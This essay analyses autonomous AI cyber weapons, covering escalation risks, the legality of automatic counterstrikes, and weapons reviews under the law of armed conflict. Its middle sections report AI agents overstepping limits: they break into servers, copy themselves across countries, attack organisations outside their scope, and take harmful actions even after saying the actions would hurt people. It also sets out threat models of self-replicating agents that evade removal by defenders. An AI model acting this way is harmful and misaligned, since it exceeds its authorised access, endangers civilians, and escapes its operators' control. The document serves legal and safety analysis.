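Scharre's main comparison is with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. An investment firm began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, through a program that set its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them. This raised the trading volume, so the first program sold faster. The contracts lost 3% of their value in four minutes and pulled other markets down. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law says the Dow Jones average fell by over 9% in five minutes.

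The crash ended when an automatic safeguard paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices soon recovered, and regulators and exchanges cancelled tens of thousands of trades. Automatic pauses are now routine, and on one day in August 2015 rapid price changes triggered more than 1,200 of them.

Scharre points out that the selling program might have done no harm on a calmer day. So a military would not discover the danger by testing its own program alone, because the interaction also depends on software that the enemy keeps secret.

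In a war, no outside authority can pause both sides or cancel the damage afterwards. But the comparison with a market crash overstates the danger in one respect, because either country can end an exchange by limiting its own replies, while no single trader can stop a crash. If A's program could reply only once before waiting for a person, the spiral would stop there, whatever B's program was built to do. A would have to give up repeated counterstrikes at machine speed, which its commanders might resist if they thought the attack was deliberate.

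### MonsterMind and the forged origin

In 2014 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, told *Wired* about an alleged American program called MonsterMind. According to the passage quoted in Reason's *New Snowden Profile in Wired Reveals New NSA Secrets Like 'MonsterMind'*, the software would watch for traffic that looked like an attack, block it and "automatically fire back, with no human involvement". *Wired* described the program as "in the works", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*. Nobody has publicly proved that it exists, and in 2018 Scharre knew of no public example of an automated counterstrike.

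Snowden was concerned because attackers often route their attacks through other countries. He imagined someone in China making an attack appear to come from Russia, leading the United States to end up "shooting back at a Russian hospital". Reuters' *Cyber war program 'MonsterMind' could ignite accidental conflicts, warns Edward Snowden* (2014) also reported his warning that the program could hurt countries caught in the middle.

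Suppose an attacker takes over a hospital's computer in country B and uses it to attack country A. A's automatic program correctly identifies that computer as the last machine in the chain and disables it. B has now suffered a real attack from A. If B also has an automatic program, it can trace this attack accurately and hit back at A, so better tracing by B would not help. The attacker therefore has to deceive only one program, once, to start an exchange of attacks between two countries that had not attacked each other.

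Robert Work, a US deputy secretary of defence, told Scharre that he would let a machine launch a cyber counterattack in defensive cases where everyone "coming at you" is a bad guy. If an attacker forges the origin of an attack, the software may treat this condition as met when it isn't. Work himself recognised the danger that a counterattack could disable a control system and crash an aeroplane without anyone having decided to shoot one down.

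Most of MonsterMind's defensive value would come from blocking attacks, which doesn't require knowing who sent them. A defender can also fight malware on its own computers, as the NATO group designed its defensive agent to do. A mistake there would mainly hurt the defender. Striking back adds the risk of hitting a bystander, and it may not stop an attacker who can move to another hijacked machine.

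### Whether the law allows an automatic reply

International law gives a state four main grounds for responding to a hostile cyber operation outside an armed conflict. Stroppa's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* examines whether software could act on each without a person deciding.

| Ground | What must happen first | What the reply may do | Must the state know who attacked? |
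|---|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | An armed attack, meaning one of the gravest uses of force | Use force that is necessary, proportionate and prompt | Yes, though states disagree about whether the attacker must be a state |
| Countermeasures | A breach of international law by another state | Temporarily break an obligation to that state, without using force | Yes |
| Necessity | A grave and imminent danger to an essential interest | Break an obligation if there is no other way, without seriously harming another state's essential interests | No |
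| Retorsion | Any unfriendly act | Only things that are lawful anyway, such as expelling diplomats or slowing hostile traffic | No |

Stroppa concludes that current software could not reliably meet the conditions for the first three grounds, but that states could cautiously use it for retorsion. Self-defence is also a difficult basis for an automatic reply because it requires an armed attack, which is a high threshold. When Stroppa wrote, no state had publicly called any cyber operation an armed attack. The United States takes a broader view than most, holding that any illegal use of force can trigger the right of self-defence.

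A state can take countermeasures against lesser attacks, but it normally has to call on the other state to stop first. It also acts at its own risk, so an honest mistake is no excuse if its program hits an innocent country. Necessity fits a program like MonsterMind better, since a state in grave danger could shut down the machine attacking it without knowing who was behind the attack. But the state must have no other way to protect itself, and blocking the traffic will often be enough. A claim of necessity might also fail if the program disabled a hospital, because that could seriously harm an essential interest of the hospital's country.

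The law would not necessarily stop the exchange either. If A wrongly attacks B's hospital, B may be entitled to take countermeasures against A. A has no right to answer a lawful reply with countermeasures of its own, but its program may record the reply as a new attack and respond anyway.

Stroppa argues that programmers can't encode the scale and effects of an attack because these are qualitative. That argument is weaker now that AI models can weigh written evidence without a programmer turning every consideration into a rule. Her other arguments don't depend on how capable the software is. Evidence about who ordered an attack may come from human informants and never appear on the network. France holds that invoking necessity is a political decision to be made case by case, and a better model would not make it a technical one.

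Stroppa suggests that software could automatically gain access to an attacker's network but let the state decide what to do there. This would be safer than an automatic counterstrike, but it isn't clearly lawful, since states tend to regard cyber espionage as a violation of their sovereignty.

### Why cyber exchanges have stayed small

So far, states have been restrained. Albania responded to a 2022 cyberattack on its government by breaking off diplomatic relations with Iran. Stroppa notes that states generally prefer small operations, which are cheaper and less likely to provoke a full response. Israel, Syria, Turkey and Pakistan have all shot down drones they believed had entered their airspace, and none of these incidents led to a larger conflict. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre conceded that there are no real historical examples of accidental wars, and doubted that an incident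 between drones would cause a full-scale war unless leaders wanted an excuse.

This is good evidence that people tend to limit their responses, but much weaker evidence about automatic counterstrikes, because people would not be choosing the response. Albania's government had time to consider what to do, which it would not have had if a program had replied within seconds.

People would still have to decide whether to go to war. Scharre thinks a physical war is unlikely to spiral out of control in seconds, because missiles and ships take time to move, but that a "flash cyberwar" is a real possibility. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that putting a person in the loop may only delay escalation unless there is some way to halt it on all sides. But a delay can be enough to prevent escalation, as it was in 1995, when President Yeltsin waited to see where a Norwegian rocket was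 heading.

The most plausible danger is therefore that software will do serious damage before leaders know what is happening, and leave them with a crisis that is harder to calm, not that it will start a war by itself. Even the first danger depends on states deploying programs that strike back across borders. Wilson and Donnelly write in *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare* (2026) that AI systems cannot currently fight a fully autonomous cyber war with each other. That fits what states are publicly known to have done, though the 2026 break-ins showed that agents can already carry out intrusions by themselves.

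### The case for a catastrophe

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues that an AI cyber weapon could cause a catastrophe without being superintelligent. The catastrophes it considers involve enormous losses, with the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami near the bottom of the scale.

They argue that states will probably design these agents to attack electricity, fuel and water systems, because threatening those systems is a powerful way to coerce another country. A small country without nuclear weapons might also want an agent that would retaliate even if an enemy destroyed its government. They expect states to deploy agents before testing them properly, because each state fears that its rivals will deploy theirs first. An agent might then escape during development, or an operation might go wrong.

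The agent might next copy itself, either because its designers built it to or because it worked out that copies would help it finish its task. Once copies were running in many countries and organisations, no single owner could shut them all down. Dubber and Lazar also imagine an agent that splits its AI model across several machines and keeps spare pieces elsewhere, so the surviving machines can replace any that defenders remove.

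Physical weapons can't copy themselves. A rogue armed drone runs out of fuel and ammunition, and Dubber and Lazar compare losing control of one to an industrial accident. A self-copying agent runs on computers and electricity that other people pay for, and it can use each machine it takes over to reach more.

AI agents also face supply limits, because they can't make full copies of themselves without finding suitable computers. NotPetya was only a few hundred kilobytes and could run on an ordinary office computer. A large AI model may need a hundred gigabytes of storage and expensive specialised processors, which relatively few computers have.

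States also have reasons to be careful. A self-copying weapon can spread back to the country that launched it, as NotPetya did when it hit Russian companies. US Army Cyber Command says it still keeps a person in the loop, which is some evidence against the prediction that states will rush. But an army may be less cautious in wartime, and a government that wants revenge after its own destruction may not care whether anyone can recall the weapon.

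### What copying agents have done so far

In 2025, Dubber and Lazar thought that specialised AI tools could already handle almost every stage of a cyber attack. The main thing missing was a reliable planner to direct the whole operation. The 2026 tests showed that this gap had narrowed a great deal.

In a direct test of copying, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, told AI agents to break into a test server and install a working copy of an AI model there. The best freely downloadable model tested, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs (33%). Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 (81%), though it installed a Qwen model because it had no access to its own model files. Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in only 2 of 36. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

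In another experiment, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a machine in Canada. The model broke into a machine in the United States and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened.

Longer chains may be much harder. A larger model, Qwen3.5-122B, succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, where the targets had different flaws. The researchers restarted each step from a successful copy. If the steps were independent, the chance of completing all three in a row would be

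0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001

or about one in 1,000.

The targets were also easy. Each had one simple flaw, no active defences and login details stored where the agent could find them. The researchers gave the agent the target's address and made sure the machine had the right processors. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle is probably finding suitable machines on the open internet, which they didn't test.

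The steps in Dubber and Lazar's argument therefore have very different amounts of evidence behind them:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| States seek AI agents for cyber attack | Observed, in official statements and documents |
| States attack infrastructure | Observed in attacks that people directed, such as those on Ukraine's grid |
| States deploy agents before testing them properly | Conjecture |
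| Agents leave their scope and enter outside systems | Observed in tests |
| An agent copies an AI model onto a machine it has broken into | Observed in experiments on easy targets |
| Copies find suitable new machines by themselves | Conjecture |
| Copies survive a determined effort to remove them | Conjecture for AI agents |
| Surviving copies cause a catastrophe | Conjecture |

An agent must also have some reason to copy itself. Air and colleagues told theirs to. They report that AISI's tests showed a sharp rise in the ability to self-copy between 2023 and 2025, but no spontaneous attempts. The lack of spontaneous attempts is reassuring about commercial models used for ordinary work, but less so about a weapon, because its designers might want it to copy itself.

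### Fragility

Dubber and Lazar consider the objection that AI agents are too fragile to work for long without people. They reply that computer networks are easier to understand than battlefields, because data travels in standard formats with labels that software can read. They add that WannaCry and NotPetya together caused more than $14 billion of damage, though neither could adapt.

The second point is stronger than the first. The labels on network traffic help less than Dubber and Lazar suggest, because they show where data is going but not who depends on the machine that receives it. The agents in the 2026 tests could read networks well and still attack the wrong organisation.

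Such mistakes don't make a catastrophe less likely. A fragile agent is fairly safe if it stops working, but not if it keeps attacking the wrong target. The objection is stronger against the idea that an agent could keep itself running for months while defenders try to remove it. NotPetya isn't evidence for that idea, because its spread was destructive but brief.

### Whether defenders could find the copies

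Dubber and Lazar also argue that an AI model could move between networks before defenders noticed, despite its large files. They cite thefts of hundreds of gigabytes from large organisations that nobody noticed in time. They also argue that a careful agent would install its full model on only a few suitable machines and leave much smaller programs elsewhere.

Defenders might not notice the copying quickly. The largest model that Air and colleagues copied was about 119 gigabytes, and they point out that large transfers are normal at sites with the right processors. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas organisations typically take days to detect an intruder. But a model that keeps running on expensive processors gives their owner more chances to notice it than a single theft of data would. The smaller programs would be harder to find, but they couldn't plan anything without a model to direct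 them.

Dubber and Lazar also say that defenders must find every copy. That is true if they want to be certain that the agent has gone, but they can bring an outbreak under control without it. Let m be the average number of suitable machines that each copy attacks before someone removes it, and s the chance that an attack produces a new copy. Each copy then produces on average

R = m × s

new copies. The number of copies grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. At the 33% success rate of Qwen3.6-27B, each copy would have to attack more than three suitable machines for the outbreak to grow. At 6%, it would have to attack about 17. Well-defended machines would raise both numbers. If defenders reduced R to 0.8, an outbreak of 1,000 copies would fall to about 107 after ten generations and to about one after 31.

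The danger is that R might not stay low. The Conficker worm, which appeared in 2008, infected an estimated 8 to 15 million computers at one point. Its makers released new versions whenever defenders found a way to stop it, until a group of industry experts brought it under control. Scharre thinks Conficker's basic weakness was that people had to write its updates, so it could adapt only at human speed.

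An AI agent might not have this weakness. In 2018 Mike Walker, who ran DARPA's automated hacking contest, told Scharre that nobody knew how to build software that could write new code towards a goal. AI agents now do this routinely. If an agent could keep finding new ways into machines, R might rise above 1 again each time defenders brought it down, and a single overlooked copy could restart the outbreak. But defenders can use similar agents to find and repair flaws, and they can work together openly, while the weapon has to avoid detection.

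Splitting one model across many networks would make it harder to remove, but Dubber and Lazar admitted that slow and unreliable connections would limit how well it worked. They expected engineers to solve this problem within a few years. Until someone does, the self-repairing network is the most speculative part of their argument.

### A ban

Dubber and Lazar doubt that a ban would work. Cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny, and a state that showed inspectors the security flaws it exploits would make those flaws useless. Code also leaks, as when a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the National Security Agency. Dubber and Lazar add that a ban might make defenders complacent.

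In Dubber and Lazar's account, the danger begins with states rushing to deploy agents because they fear their rivals. An agreement that slowed even a few of the most capable states would reduce that pressure and leave fewer advanced weapons to leak. Dubber and Lazar are right that inspectors couldn't verify a ban the way they can count missiles, and that criminals would ignore it. But their request that states not give such agents to proxy groups also relies on restraint that outsiders can't easily check. Their warning about complacency is speculative, since a government can sign a treaty and still pay for better defences.

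## Whether the law of armed conflict permits an unpredictable cyber weapon

No treaty bans a cyber weapon merely for being unpredictable. In Liivoja and Väljataga's volume, Alec Tattersall and Damian Copeland, two specialists in weapons law, found no specific rule against autonomous cyber weapons. The law of armed conflict has general rules about whom attackers may target (distinction), how much harm to civilians they may risk (proportionality) and how much care they must take (precautions). Unpredictability matters when it prevents an attacker from following those rules. Most of the rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty with 174 parties. The United States has not ratified it but accepts distinction and proportionality as customary law.

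Suppose a country at war plans to send bombers past its enemy's air defences. Shortly before the raid, a commander proposes to release an AI agent with orders to disable the air-defence network. The network's radars and command posts exchange data through a commercial internet provider, which a civilian hospital also uses for patient records, laboratory results and ambulance calls. The commander has given the agent no target list or expiry time, and will lose contact with it once it is inside the provider's systems. Nobody has tested how often the agent fails.

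### When a cyber operation is an attack

The strictest rules apply only to an "attack", which Article 49 of the Protocol defines as an act of violence against the adversary. This threshold differs from that of an "armed attack", which entitles a state to use force in self-defence. Lawyers judge violence by its consequences, so malware that destroys a turbine is an attack, while malware that only copies documents is not. Operations that stop a system from working without damaging anything are harder to classify.

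Lawyers usually start with the *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to how existing law applies to cyber operations. NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE) brought together the experts who wrote it, but it represents their views, not those of NATO or any state. The 2017 second edition treats a cyber operation as an attack if one can reasonably expect it to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. The experts disagreed about whether loss of function counts as damage. Some thought it never did. Most thought it did if the repair would require replacing physical parts, and some would also count having to reinstall the operating system or essential data. A few thought it was enough that the system no longer worked.

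States are divided too. France's defence ministry said in 2019 that an operation is an attack if the target stops providing its service, even temporarily, as long as the adversary has to do something to restore it. Israel's deputy attorney general said in 2020 that only expected physical damage counts. If the agent wipes the radars' computers and technicians can restore them from backups, it has carried out an attack by France's test but not by Israel's.

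Israel's narrow definition of an attack has some historical support, since states have never treated jamming an enemy's radio as an attack. A broad definition might also discourage commanders from using software instead of a bomb. But Israel's definition would let a state shut down a civilian bank for a month without breaking the ban on attacking civilian objects. France's test seems better because it covers the bank shutdown but excludes most jamming, which ends when the jammer is switched off.

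A third edition of the manual may address the split. CCDCOE has invited experts to suggest changes that reflect what states have since said and done, and Michael Schmitt, who directed the second edition, is also directing the third, according to the University of Reading. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (2025) reports their contribution on settling disputes peacefully, probably for the new edition. The centre doesn't appear to have announced a publication date. The 2017 edition predates the French and Israeli statements, so it is a poor guide to where states now stand.

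In the air-defence case, the effect on the hospital may settle whether the operation is an attack. Even on the narrowest view, an operation is an attack if planners can expect it to kill or injure people, including bystanders. If planners can foresee that losing the connection would delay ambulances long enough for patients to die, the operation is an attack whatever happens to the radars. If the hospital could manage safely on paper for a night, the answer still depends on the dispute about loss of function.

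Even in operations that fall short of an attack, armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians, and hospitals have special protection. But the proportionality rule and the detailed precautions apply only to attacks, so whether an operation counts as an attack largely determines how much the commander has to find out. The rest of the analysis assumes that the operation is an attack.

### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

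A lawful weapon can be used unlawfully. Rifles are lawful, for example, but firing one into a crowd of civilians is a crime. Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I covers both unlawful uses and unlawful weapons. It bans attacks that the attacker does not direct at a specific military objective. It also bans weapons that an attacker cannot direct at such an objective, and weapons whose effects an attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. A weapon that fits either description in all its ordinary uses is unlawful by nature.

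The word "cannot" sets a high threshold for prohibiting a weapon. People can still direct a weapon that sometimes hits the wrong target, and a weapon's effects can stay within known limits even when its behavior is unpredictable, as with the AI agent on an isolated radar computer.

Lawyers disagree about whether one lawful use is enough for a weapon to pass review. The law professor Peter Margulies, in his chapter of the volume, writes that a weapon passes if the state can find some use that complies with the law. An attack on the isolated radar would be enough. Tattersall and Copeland instead examine the weapon's "normal or expected use", so reviewers would learn little from a successful trial on an isolated radar if the state is buying the agent to move through commercial providers' networks. Tattersall and Copeland's approach fits the treaty better, because Article 36 requires states to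 determine whether international law would prohibit a weapon "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers could therefore approve the agent for isolated targets and prohibit it on shared networks.

A general-purpose agent would probably not be unlawful by nature, since its operators can give it a target and restrict where it goes. A weapon that copies itself without limit and damages whatever it reaches, as NotPetya did, would be unlawful by nature. Stuxnet is harder to classify because its sabotage was precise but its code spread to many thousands of other computers. Tattersall and Copeland leave it to states to decide whether code left on those computers counts as an effect of the weapon. If it does, the designers might have to make the weapon stop spreading or erase itself from machines that are not targets. The law imposes no general duty to clean up after an attack, although a 2003 protocol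 deals with unexploded bombs and shells.

The commander's agent is therefore probably a lawful weapon. That doesn't settle whether the commander may use it in this way.

### Distinction

Article 48 requires armed forces to direct their operations only against military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage. The radars and command posts easily qualify. A provider's server can also qualify if the enemy uses it to carry air-defence data, even if civilians depend on it too, but a server that carries only the hospital's data does not.

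Before an attack, a commander has to know that the intended target is a military objective and that the weapon will attack that target and not something else. With a guided missile, the crew can check a building and then aim at it. With an autonomous cyber agent, the commander has checked only a description, such as "the air-defence network", and the agent decides which machines fit it. Unless the commander has good grounds for believing that the agent can tell an air-defence server from a hospital server, the commander has not really directed the attack at the air-defence network.

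The law doesn't require certainty. Tattersall and Copeland quote Schmitt's 2013 remark that for both humans and machines "the standard is always one of reasonableness". A commander who makes an honest and reasonable mistake about a target has not broken the law. But such a mistake is now harder to call a surprise, since in the 2026 tests an agent attacked a real company because its name was nearly the same as the intended target's.

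The agent also needs a rule for cases of doubt. Under Article 52(3), attackers must then presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not serving the military. An agent that attacks whenever the evidence slightly favours a military use would fit that presumption poorly. An agent that spares machines whose use is in doubt would comply better but might fail to disable the network.

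### Proportionality

Even a precise attack on a military objective is unlawful if the attacker expects it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The commander must therefore forecast both how much the raid would gain from disabled radars and what would happen to the hospital and its patients. Mere inconvenience, such as a slow connection, doesn't count as civilian harm under this rule.

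Suppose that the commander's staff put the chance of the hospital losing its connection overnight at 5%, and expect two patients to die if it does. The average harm is

0.05 × 2 = 0.1 deaths per operation

Lawyers disagree about whether to weigh possible harm by its likelihood, as this calculation does, or to count only probable harm. If only probable harm counts, the commander could ignore the 5% risk. That position is hard to defend for a weapon that a state plans to use often, because 100 such operations would cut off about five hospitals and kill about ten patients.

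Suppose instead that nobody has tested the agent, and the staff can only put the chance between 1% and 50%. The average then lies between 0.02 and 1 death, a fiftyfold range. The Protocol has no formula for comparing deaths with military advantage, and commanders often work with rough estimates, but a range this wide gives the commander almost nothing to compare. Unreliability also lowers the expected military advantage, because an agent that often fails to disable the radars gives the bombers less protection.

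In the Galić case of 2003, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected. Under this test, a commander who foresees little harm only because they know little about the network may still break the rule. The commander here knows that the agent is untested and that the provider serves civilians. A reasonable person with that knowledge would not assume that the hospital was safe.

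The commander could leave the comparison of harm and advantage to the agent. Tattersall and Copeland wrote in 2021 that no algorithm could analyse proportionality as people do, although military software already estimated the damage that conventional bombs would do to their surroundings. AI models can now write out such a comparison, but in the 2026 tests several agents attacked in situations where, when questioned, they said that an attack would harm real people. A commander would therefore need evidence that the agent's judgement controlled its actions.

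### Precautions in attack

Article 57 lists what attackers must do to protect civilians. Most of these duties require only what is "feasible", meaning practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. The table below applies the duties to the air-defence case.

| Duty | What it would require of the commander |
|---|---|
| Take constant care to spare civilians | Consider the hospital throughout the operation, including while the agent is still searching |
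| Do everything feasible to verify the target | Find out which of the provider's machines carry air-defence data |
| Choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm | Jam the radars instead, if this is feasible, works as well and endangers the hospital less |
| Choose the least dangerous of several targets that offer a similar advantage | Attack a command post with its own cable rather than the provider's main hub |
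| Cancel or suspend the attack if the target proves to be civilian or the expected harm excessive | Keep a way to stop the agent, or give it a reliable way to stop itself |
| Warn civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit | Possibly nothing, because a warning could alert the air defences |

The duty to choose the means of attack carefully can favour using the agent. If the only other way to protect the bombers is to destroy the provider's building, the agent may be safer for civilians even though it is unpredictable.

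Cancelling an attack is a bigger problem. Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor who advised American commanders in Iraq, writes in his chapter that nobody can call back a shell once it is fired, so the duty to cancel lasts only until launch. Yet he also writes that all autonomous weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack based on evidence they receive from outside or gather themselves. These statements are easier to reconcile for a shell, which lands within minutes, than for an agent that works for days. For example, the hospital might have a working backup line when the agent is launched and lose it the next morning.

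Releasing the agent shouldn't end the commander's duty the way firing a shell does. A commander who chooses a weapon that will be out of contact for days has to justify that choice of means. If a shorter operation or a maintained link is feasible and would make civilians safer without giving up the military advantage, the commander must choose it.

### Whether a person must make each judgement

The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks must themselves make these judgements in context. It concludes that designers must build weapons that let them do so. Jensen disagrees. In his view, Article 57 prescribes an analysis but doesn't require a human to perform it, and software may one day perform it better.

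Jensen supports this by pointing out that states disagree. Greece and Germany have said that the law requires some human control over the choice of targets. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, said in 2019 that human control could be a useful means of following the law but should not be "an end in itself". Britain would assess control over a weapon's whole life, from design to use, without requiring a person to take part in every action. Jensen infers that states have not agreed on a ban. He proposes that the standard should be the best possible application of the law, whether a person or a machine achieves it.

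He also borrows an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof. A fighter pilot is sent to bomb a position in bad weather and cannot see the target. The pilot relies on the staff who approved the target, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system, and does no legal analysis. Air forces do this routinely. The example shows that the person who releases a weapon need not judge the target. However, somebody on the staff judged that particular target before the flight, whereas no one has looked at the individual machines in the air-defence case.

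Article 57 also creates a difficulty for Jensen, because it places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Tattersall and Copeland quote the Pentagon's law of war manual, under which the rules on attacks bind persons and not weapons. People may be allowed to rely on software's analysis, but they need good reasons to trust it. Jensen partly accepts this, since he makes his permission depend on rigorous weapons reviews and places duties on everyone from developers to senior commanders. His argument refutes the claim that the law forbids all machine judgement, but it gives little support to a commander who uses an untested agent.

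Schmitt takes a similar view of the law but puts more weight on what people decide beforehand. In a 2013 article with Jeffrey Thurnher, he argued that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves and that people could make many of the necessary judgements before launch. For example, a commander could set the most civilian harm that a weapon may risk when it attacks a given kind of target. That limit remains appropriate only while the facts behind it hold. Disabling a radar might justify some risk to civilians while bombers are overhead but almost none once they have landed, so a limit set at launch can become far too high within hours.

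Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, would also let states do much of the work in advance, on the grounds that a cyber defender may have only seconds to respond. In return he would require four kinds of precaution, wherever they are feasible:

- reconnaissance, which includes mapping the enemy's networks before any fighting and spying if necessary
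- coordination, in which the agent relies on more than one algorithm or sensor, and often a second system that watches the first
- repairs, such as supplying a software patch to people whom the operation has harmed by accident
- regular review of how the agents perform in the field

Margulies argues that these measures would satisfy the duty to take precautions in war, but does not claim that they would prevent every disproportionate attack. Reconnaissance would help the commander most, because a map of the provider's network could show whether the hospital is at risk. The map has to be recent, since administrators keep changing their networks. A second system helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first, which is common among AI models.

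Repairs are the weakest of the four, and Margulies concedes in the book version that they are the least practicable and the furthest from existing law. He would still let a patch reduce the harm that lawyers attribute to an attack. That seems right only if the attacker planned the patch and could rely on it arriving in time, because proportionality depends on what the attacker expected at the start. Even if a patch restores a hospital's records, it can't undo deaths caused by delayed ambulances.

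The most defensible position is that people may make these judgements in advance for a whole operation, but only for situations they can foresee with reasonable confidence. The less predictable the agent and the longer it operates, the fewer such situations there are.

### What a weapons review examines

Article 36 requires parties to the Protocol that are studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon to check whether international law would prohibit it. States outside the Protocol may have a narrower duty under customary law. By 2021, 14 states had publicly acknowledged carrying out reviews under Article 36, and China, Russia, Japan and South Korea had said at United Nations talks that they reviewed weapons. Tattersall and Copeland named only Britain, Australia and the United States as states that had said they would review cyber weapons.

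An ordinary legal review examines the weapon itself. For a new rifle, reviewers ask whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether soldiers can aim it. They presume that soldiers will use it lawfully, and leave the choice of targets to commanders. Tattersall and Copeland argue that this presumption fails when software makes part of that choice. Reviewers must then also examine the weapon's use, by testing whether it can follow the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions in the situations its owners expect.

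They also consider which parts of the software to review. A state could examine only the parts that select and attack targets, leaving out those that gather intelligence or gain access, or it could review every part that might cause serious harm, as engineers do with safety-critical software in aircraft. The second approach suits an AI agent better because the same model searches the network, chooses the target and decides how to attack it, so there is no separate targeting component to examine.

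Tattersall and Copeland propose that reviewers concentrate on whether they can predict the weapon's effects, using five stages of evidence. Reading the code is not enough, and may not be possible if the program runs to millions of lines. For the air-defence agent, reviewers could first examine its code and training data, and second, run it against a copy of one air-defence server. Third, they could simulate the whole provider, including the hospital, and fourth, connect the simulation to a physical scale model. Fifth, they could try parts of the agent on a live network, probably leaving out anything that causes damage. The last two stages won't always be possible. Reviewers may also get no data back from a cyber weapon after an attack, so they have to rely on tests more than they would for a missile.

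A Pentagon advisory board found that conventional munitions typically work 95% to 99% of the time. Tattersall and Copeland say designers might, for example, require 98% to 99% certainty that an object is a military objective. They expect states to demand more than the legal minimum for some time. But a percentage per decision can be misleading, because small chances of error add up. If the agent classifies 50 machines, has a 99% chance of being right about each, and makes errors independently, the chance of at least one error is about 39.5%. Reviewers therefore need to know the error rate for a whole operation and what the errors would hit.

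### When software changes

A state normally reviews a weapon when it acquires the weapon, modifies it substantially, or takes on a new treaty obligation that affects it. Software complicates reviews of modifications because developers update it constantly and some of it keeps learning. Tattersall and Copeland suggest that replacing the technique a weapon uses to break in might not require a new review if the weapon still has the same effects on the same network. Changing how the weapon spreads, how it does damage or what it targets would require one.

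They would repeat the review of software that learns whenever its changes are more than trivial. They let states decide whether to measure those changes by the code or by the results. Results are the better measure, because a small change in a model can alter its behaviour greatly and a large one may barely affect it. They expect reviews to become continuous, with checks after further training and after use in the field.

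Replacing an agent's AI model should always lead to a new review, even if the tools and target stay the same. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions far more often than Opus 5, so a state that treated the switch from one to the other as a routine update would be using an unreviewed weapon. Standing instructions also affect an agent's behaviour, as the operator's note that stopped Opus 4.7 showed. Reviewers should therefore approve a specific combination of model, tools and instructions, and review it again when any of them changes significantly.

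### Which added facts would change the answer

The air-defence operation as proposed would probably be unlawful. The commander has no sound basis for believing the agent will attack the right machines or for estimating the danger to the hospital. The commander has also skipped precautions that seem feasible.

A target list could change that. Suppose analysts map the provider's network and identify 12 servers that carry only air-defence data, and a separate program blocks any command to other machines. Fanelli and Conti recommend control features of this kind. The commander has verified the targets, and the agent decides only how to disable them. If the hospital doesn't depend on any of the 12, little civilian harm is likely and the attack is probably lawful, even though nobody can predict the agent's exact steps. If one of the servers turns out to carry the hospital's ambulance calls as well,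 it may still be a military objective, but the commander must remove it from the list or show that the harm would not be excessive.

An expiry time would not be enough by itself. If the agent shuts down after six hours, it can't continue attacking after the raid, when the military advantage has gone, but without a list it could still disable the hospital's server in the first minute. An expiry time matters when the commander's information is good but will soon be out of date, because a list that analysts checked this evening may justify an attack tonight but not one next week.

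A tested failure rate could change the answer in either direction. Suppose the agent has the list but can get around the program that enforces it, and any such failure would cut off the hospital and kill two patients on average. If the agent fails in one of every 1,000 realistic tests, the average harm is 0.002 deaths per operation, which the protection of several bomber crews could well justify. If it fails in one of every five, the average is 0.4 deaths. The commander then knows that the hospital is in serious danger and would find it much harder to defend the attack or explain why nobody fixed the fault first.

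The tests must also measure the rate under conditions like those of the planned attack. If they used only isolated military networks, the commander still lacks the estimate that the proportionality rule requires.

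## Who answers for harm that nobody intended

Most state cyber operations take place in peacetime, when the rules on distinction and proportionality don't apply. The main limits then are the duty to respect other states' sovereignty, the ban on intervening in their affairs and the ban on using force. A state at war still owes these duties to states outside the war.

Suppose country A is at war with country B. An officer in A's military cyber command launches an AI agent to disable the pumps at a naval fuel depot in B, then loses contact with it. The agent gets into the network of an engineering company that maintains both the depot and a water utility in country C, which is neutral. It mistakes the utility's controllers for part of the depot and shuts them down. Two pumps burn out, and 200,000 people have no running water for four days, which nobody in A wanted.

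### Whether a state can break the law by accident

A state commits a wrong under international law if an act is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the Articles on State Responsibility, set no general requirement that the state meant to do wrong and left the question of intent to each rule. Schmitt's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention* (2020) answers this question for the first two rules below, and Haataja covers all three.

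| Rule | What breaks it | Must the state intend it? | The water utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Damage or lasting loss of function on another state's territory, or interference with a function that only governments perform | No | Probably a breach, because the pumps burned out |
| Non-intervention | Coercing another state over matters it may decide freely | Yes | No breach, because A wasn't trying to make C do anything |
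| Use of force | Effects comparable to those of a conventional military attack | Probably not | Arguable, because the physical damage was real but small |

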